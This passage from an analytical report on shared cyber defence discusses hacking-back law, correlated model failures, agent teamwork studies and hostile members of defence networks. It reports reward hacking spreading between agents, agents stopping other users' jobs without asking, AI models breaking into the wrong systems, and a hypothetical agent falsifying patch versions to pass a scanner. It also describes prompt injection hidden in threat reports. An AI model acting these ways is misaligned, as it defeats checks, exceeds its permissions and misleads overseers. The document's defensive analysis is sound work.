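| Suspend a rented server | A customer whose server the attacker hijacked | The hosting company's software, with a human review within an hour | Restart the server from a saved copy |
| Redirect a domain name | The name's rightful owner and visitors | The registry, or a court if the owner objects | Restore the old settings |
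| Change files on someone else's computer | The computer's owner | Police with a warrant | Restore a backup, if there is one |

Automatic actions could also expire after a few hours unless a person renews them, so that nobody stays cut off because a reviewer forgot. The server's owner would need a contact who can answer at night, and somebody would have to pay for the damage from mistakes. Otherwise a hosting company has a reason to wait for a court order, since a wrong decision harms its customers, who may sue.

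ICANN made some of these preparations after Conficker. It created a standing process for registries to request a fee waiver during an attack, and began to identify a security contact for every country's registry. The group also had some practice in reversing errors, having wrongly shut down a few legitimate websites and promptly restored them. Researchers noticed that infected computers would all contact a domain name owned by Southwest Airlines on March 13, so the airline redirected the name in advance, which kept the traffic from overwhelming its website.

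A court's approval does not prevent mistakes. In June 2014 Microsoft obtained an order that gave it control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose free service criminals were using. Microsoft meant to filter out only the criminals, but its servers could not handle the traffic, and many legitimate users lost their connections. It returned the domains within days. The judge had heard only Microsoft's side, as is common when a warning would let criminals escape. In such cases, a technical expert on call could question the plan on behalf of the affected customers.

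### Why the law forbids hacking back

None of these arrangements would let the hospital break into the attacker's server, even to delete the stolen records. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids entering other people's computers without permission and makes no exception for victims. The 2015 information-sharing Act allows defensive measures, but not ones that substantially harm someone else's system or enter it without permission. Many other countries have similar laws.

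One reason for the ban is that attackers often work through hijacked computers, so a counter-attack may hit another victim. It may also destroy evidence or interfere with a police operation the defender doesn't know about. AI makes quick counter-attacks easier but not necessarily more accurate. In the 2026 test incidents, AI models broke into the wrong systems.

The danger grows with the number of defenders who may act alone. Suppose each of the 400 hospitals has an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a particular clinic is the attacker. There is then a 98% chance that at least one will attack it. Philosophers call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. If three independent reviewers had to agree before anyone acted, the chance of a mistaken attack would be one in a million. It would be much higher if all three used the same AI model and made the same mistakes.

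Supporters of looser rules point out that private companies run most of the internet's infrastructure, and that police are too slow and too few. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) describes a long debate over the limits on hacking back. Rodney Joffe, who led the Conficker group for a time, complained in 2009 that laws against running programs on other people's computers had stopped scientists from releasing a kind of vaccine against malicious software. Millions of machines stayed infected, so a strict ban has a drawback. But in the Emotet case, police acted on infected computers under legal authority, so defenders don't need a general right to hack back to clean up a botnet.

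The United States made a supervised exception on August 12, 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme for vetted American companies to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the programme under a national coordination centre, with one director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. Both departments must approve operations, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, so the hospitals still can't hack back on their own.

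This arrangement largely avoids the danger of 400 separate decisions, because one body approves each operation and can check whether police are already watching the same server. It helps less with speed, because approval from two departments could take much longer than an attack. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026) warns that the memorandum lacks details that will determine whether the programme works. Some of those details may be in a classified annex that Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) mentions.

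How the companies are paid could affect how much evidence they require before acting. *Missed the Marque* (Hardy, 2026) notes that CNN called them "cyber privateers", after the private ships that governments once licensed to attack enemy vessels. Privateers kept a share of what they captured, which rewarded them for finding more targets. A company paid for each server it disabled would have a similar reason to accept weak evidence. A fixed fee, with liability for careless mistakes, would reduce that temptation.

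### Attackers beyond the reach of the police

The American programme covers only foreign groups that are not part of a government, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026), so it would probably not have covered the espionage campaign that Anthropic found. Defenders also may not know in time whether an attacker works for a state. Researchers suggested that Conficker's author might be an individual, a gang or a government, and nobody ever found out which.

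The programme's legal protection also applies only in the United States. If an American company breaks into a server in Germany, German prosecutors could charge the employees responsible, because a memorandum in Washington does not make the break-in legal under German law. Because the companies act under federal direction and control, other governments may treat a mistake as an act of the United States. A foreign state could then retaliate against American hospitals or power companies that had no part in the decision.

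Governments can respond to another state's attack with sanctions, criminal charges, diplomatic pressure or their own hackers. Charges seldom lead to an arrest while the suspects stay in their own country, but they make foreign travel risky. Criminals are also hard to arrest when a country shelters them. The first version of Conficker checked for a Ukrainian keyboard, which led some analysts to suspect that its author was avoiding victims whose cases the local police might investigate. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, the group behind the Kaseya attack, at the request of the United States. This cooperation ended soon after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

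Rival governments can work together when an attacker threatens them all. The volunteers fighting the Conficker worm had expected China to be difficult, but it agreed to block the worm's domain names. Governments might cooperate in the same way against an AI system that served none of them, but they would be much less likely to if one of them benefited from the attack.

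## AI agents as members of a shared defence

Much of the delay in sharing warnings and fixes comes from waiting for people to read, approve or install something. AI agents could do most of this work in seconds. But agents that run on the same few models may all overlook the same attack, and agents that act on warnings within seconds will also act that quickly on false ones.

### Shared blind spots

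If 1,000 defenders each have an independent 2% chance of noticing an attack, the chance that they all miss it is 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. If they all run the same model and it reacts the same way everywhere, the chance is 98%. The table shows the cases in between, assuming that defenders running the same model always succeed or fail together and that different models fail independently.

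| Different models among 1,000 defenders | Chance that everybody misses the attack |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |
| 100 | 13% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 1 | 98% |

Real hospitals would do somewhat better, because a model sees different network records in each hospital and may notice in one what it misses in another. Suppose instead that a shared model has a chance b of being blind to an attack on every network, and that otherwise each defender notices it independently with probability p. The chance that all n defenders miss it is then

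b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ

This never falls below b, however many defenders join. In the earlier model of 10,000 targets, with a one-hour delay and 99% coverage, a 5% chance of a shared blind spot raises the expected number of victims from 195 to about 685.

Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion in a more general model of finance. When many agents depend on one underlying model, the group's worst-case losses and its rate of missed detections each have a floor that adding agents cannot lower. Only preventing the harm in advance or reducing the shared dependence lowers the floor. The paper uses illustrative numbers, so it shows that a floor exists but not how high it is.

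Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Hospitals that all switch to the best available models may therefore become more alike in what they miss.

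Human analysts seem to vary more than AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging three forecasts removes about as much error as averaging 1.2 independent ones if the correlation is 0.77, or 2.1 if it is 0.2.

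Defenders who work together mainly need to know how often all their models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine the rate of joint failure, so defenders cannot find their common blind spots by comparing models two at a time and have to test all of them on the same attacks.

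These studies suggest that a group of agents should examine the evidence behind a lone alarm rather than vote on it, although none of them tested models on detecting intrusions, where errors could be more alike or less alike than in these tests. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote did badly because models that were wrong usually made the same mistake. If one hospital's agent notices an attack and 399 do not, a vote would dismiss the alarm.

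### When no agent takes charge

Agents can also fail as a group even when each one is capable of the task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that ran the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

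With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for two weaker ones. But on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a team that behaves well on one task may behave badly on another.

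Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it was sending sick patients home, and to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The behaviours explained the gap much less clearly on the news task, and the researchers used another AI model to identify them in the transcripts, so other causes probably matter too.

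Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The lead alone worked for only some models.

These agents had one owner and one shared folder, so the results apply most directly to a team inside a single hospital or clearinghouse. A similar gap could arise between hospitals if twenty agents notice that a shared blocklist has stopped updating and each leaves it to another to fix. A clearinghouse could name one agent to handle each incident, but that agent would lack much of the safety lead's authority because it could not change files in 400 hospitals.

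*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies something closer to a shared defence, because each agent served a different user. In one of its four simulated settings, 4 to 16 agents shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their users' jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 7% for teams that could not and 64% for a single agent serving everybody. Larger teams often did almost nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running GPT and Qwen models often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

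In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients, and the facts about a patient sometimes arrived in several calls. In 80% of the cases where a team of Opus 5 agents failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. Three explicit instructions, including a rule against offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. A single coordinator without those instructions reached 84.3%.

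For hospitals, the scarce resource might be a maintainer's time, and each hospital's agent would have a reason to call its own report the most urgent. The clinic results suggest that faster warnings may achieve little unless each agent has standing instructions for responding to them. A shared list of priorities helped in another setting, and a clearinghouse could publish one without giving anyone orders. However, these experiments included no attacker, and the researchers chose requests that left room for compromise.

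### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from each other. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. They could submit honest code or report the fault, but their instructions forbade tricking the test. Most of the 17 experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

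When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. By the fourth round, the share of cheats had risen to 30% where honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12% where they posted warnings. A separate experiment with teams showed that warnings had to come early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed no verdict on the cheat yet, and 82% did if it showed that the cheat had already been accepted.

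Cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, every agent also followed the rule on a second problem.

Agents that defend hospitals could cheat in a similar way. An agent that fails to install a patch might change the version number that a compliance scanner reads. If a shared record lists this as a successful repair, other hospitals' agents may copy it, and the ISAC will believe coverage is 99% when it is much lower. Nobody has reported such a case, and agents in separate hospitals would probably see less of each other's work than Vaid's did. A clearinghouse could still reduce the risk by trying the attack against a repaired test machine before it recommends a repair method.

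A related danger in Nagaraj and Lee's theory is that a compromised agent may persuade its peers to do something harmful as well as infect their machines. Dividing a network into isolated parts does not contain an outbreak that can spread by persuasion alone.

### Trials on test networks

Researchers have tested teams of defending agents against intruders mainly in simulations. TTCP, a defence research partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, ran the best-known trial, CAGE Challenge 4, from February to May 2024 (TTCP, 2024). Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that single agents trained by trial and error struggle with large company networks. The challenge therefore divides a network among five agents. Each sees only its own part and can send the others eight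 bits of information at each step. The team loses points when simulated employees cannot work.

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes how one leading team, KEEP, used the bits in its agents' messages. For each part of the network, one bit showed whether the intruder had compromised any machine, and a second showed that the agent had sent a message. Without the second bit, the other agents could not have distinguished a report of no compromise from a missing message. ISAC members have the same problem, since a hospital that sends no warnings may be safe or may have a broken detector.

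Messages from other agents can make up for an agent's limited view. In *Learning Communication Between Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents that could each see only one machine began to inspect and restore that machine solely because of other agents' reports.

KEEP loses about 97% fewer points than a team that does nothing. But Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that its losses grew sixfold against an attacker that concentrated on causing damage. They also found that the simulator silently discards any order sent to a busy agent, and deducts a point from the team if the order was to restore a machine. Deductions for restoring machines accounted for 40 of the 51 points separating KEEP from its main rival. When a supervising program waited for agents to be free before giving them orders, the two teams lost 173 and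 316 fewer points against the harsher attacker. A real clearinghouse should likewise make agents confirm that they have received and carried out each order.

*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports an early trial in which a team running the small model GPT-4o-mini lost about five times as many points as a team trained by trial and error, and took about 100 times as long. One language-model agent responded sensibly to other agents' warnings but sometimes misread who had sent them.

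Newer results are much better. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model without special training. On simulated networks of 15 to 1,010 machines, the intruder moved from one machine to another in only about 1% of steps.

In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) defended two live test networks, rather than simulated ones, against seven kinds of attack. Fixed rules handled familiar threats, and a language model looked for patterns the rules had missed. When an intruder kept returning with a stolen password, the rules only ended each session, whereas the language model went on to restrict the account. Giving the model raw security logs was impractical because even the best model read them 3.7 times too slowly.

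Rice and colleagues know of no defender in everyday use that learned its responses by trial and error. In all these tests, the defenders had one owner and none worked against the others, so the results provide little evidence about whether hospitals' agents could safely trust each other.

### Hostile members

An attacker who joins a shared defence can do harm with a single false report. Suppose the attacker poses as a clinic and reports that the server distributing the remote-access program's patches is spreading malicious files. Hospitals whose agents automatically block reported addresses would lose access to the patch, without the attacker having to break into their networks.

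The attacker can also bury true reports with false ones. Say a clearinghouse receives 10 true reports a day, and its software passes 95% of true reports and 1% of false ones. If the attacker's AI submits 10,000 plausible false reports that day, about 100 of them get through, along with 9 or 10 true ones. More than nine-tenths of the reports that reach overworked maintainers would then be false.

An attacker who only reads the shared warnings and sends nothing may be harder to notice. It learns which of its addresses defenders have discovered, which detection rules it must avoid and perhaps which flaws have no patch yet. Honest members can also end up helping an attacker, because a report may contain hidden text that tells any AI agent reading it to ignore an address or forward confidential files. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, and it can work because language models do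 not reliably distinguish the material they read from the instructions they should follow.

### How many traitors a group can tolerate

In 1980 the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved a limit on agreement among parties that may include liars. If members cannot sign their messages, n members can be sure of agreeing despite f traitors only when

n ≥ 3f + 1

Three hospitals therefore cannot tolerate even one traitor. Suppose hospital A tells B and C to switch on a block at noon, and C tells B that A said one o'clock. B cannot tell whether A gave them different times or C is lying. With a fourth hospital, B can compare three accounts and follow the majority. By the same formula, 400 hospitals can tolerate at most 133 traitors.

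With digital signatures, C can no longer alter what A said without B noticing, so honest members can agree despite any number of traitors, provided messages arrive within a known time. If messages may be delayed for an unknown time, the group again needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, even with signatures.

The theorem is useful when members must all do the same thing, such as ending an embargo at the same moment or using the same version of a blocklist. Many warnings don't need this kind of agreement, since a hospital can block an address whatever the others do. Agreement also doesn't make a report true, because if every honest agent has the same blind spot, they may all agree that an attack is harmless. And agreement doesn't stop a traitor from reading secrets.

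The limit on traitors is easier to exceed than it looks. An attacker who can register 134 fake hospitals alongside the 267 real ones can exceed it. If 134 of 400 hospitals run the same model, one hidden instruction that works on that model could also turn all 134 into traitors at once.

### Remedies and what they cost

To keep out fake hospitals, an ISAC can verify each member and issue its agent a digital certificate. Other agents can then check who sent a message and which organisation is legally responsible for it. The paperwork may put off volunteers and small clinics, and some victims want to report anonymously. The ISAC can check these victims' identities itself and remove their names before passing on their reports. Criminals can still steal an agent's key, so certificates should expire quickly, and the ISAC needs a fast way to cancel them.

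A signature shows who sent a report but not whether it is true. Reports of flaws should therefore include evidence that a clearinghouse can test, such as the hospitals' badly formed login request. The clearinghouse can then reject fake reports at little cost beyond that of the test machines. However, the evidence is dangerous if it leaks.

Nobody can rerun a past attack to confirm that it came from a particular address. A clearinghouse could wait until several members have seen the same address, but there would be more victims in the meantime. In the earlier model, about 49 targets become victims before each detection, so requiring three detections instead of one adds about 98 victims. A reasonable compromise is to impose a narrow, temporary block after a single report and wait for confirmation before doing anything more disruptive.

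Reputation scores can help a clearinghouse decide which reports to check first. But an attacker can earn a good score by reporting hundreds of its own addresses that it no longer needs, then use that score to spread one damaging lie. And a student who reports a serious flaw for the first time has no score. A clearinghouse should therefore use reputation only to order its queue, and judge every report on its evidence.

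Tiers of access limit what a spy can learn. If each of 400 members has a 0.1% chance of being a spy, there is a 33% chance that the group contains at least one. For an inner group of 20, the chance is 2%. The inner group could receive full details while everyone else receives only blocks and patches. The drawback is that members outside the inner group, probably including most small clinics, have to install these without being able to judge them.

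Deliberately mixing models reduces shared blind spots, but only partly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as expected if the models failed independently. Defenders therefore have to measure how often their models fail together, and again after every update. Comparing the models' outputs is a partial shortcut, because *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models with more similar outputs tended to share more failures.

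Variety can also mean using a weaker model, which may miss attacks that the best one would catch. A hospital could avoid many of these misses by running the best model it can afford and adding detectors that are not language models, such as fixed rules and decoy computers. BlueSTAR's rules keep working when its language model is unavailable or refuses to respond.

Human approval is the last protection against a convincing lie. If a person takes half an hour to approve an action, an attacker who hits 50 targets an hour reaches 25 more, but that delay is worth accepting to avoid cutting hundreds of hospitals off from their patches. People who have to approve hundreds of requests a night will stop reading them, though, which is another reason to let agents make easily reversed blocks on their own. Boboila and colleagues, for example, would have an agent restrict a network's main administrator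 account but leave resetting its password to a human operator. Programs all over the network may have that password stored, and nobody can reliably list them all, so an agent that resets it during an attack could shut down the systems it is protecting.
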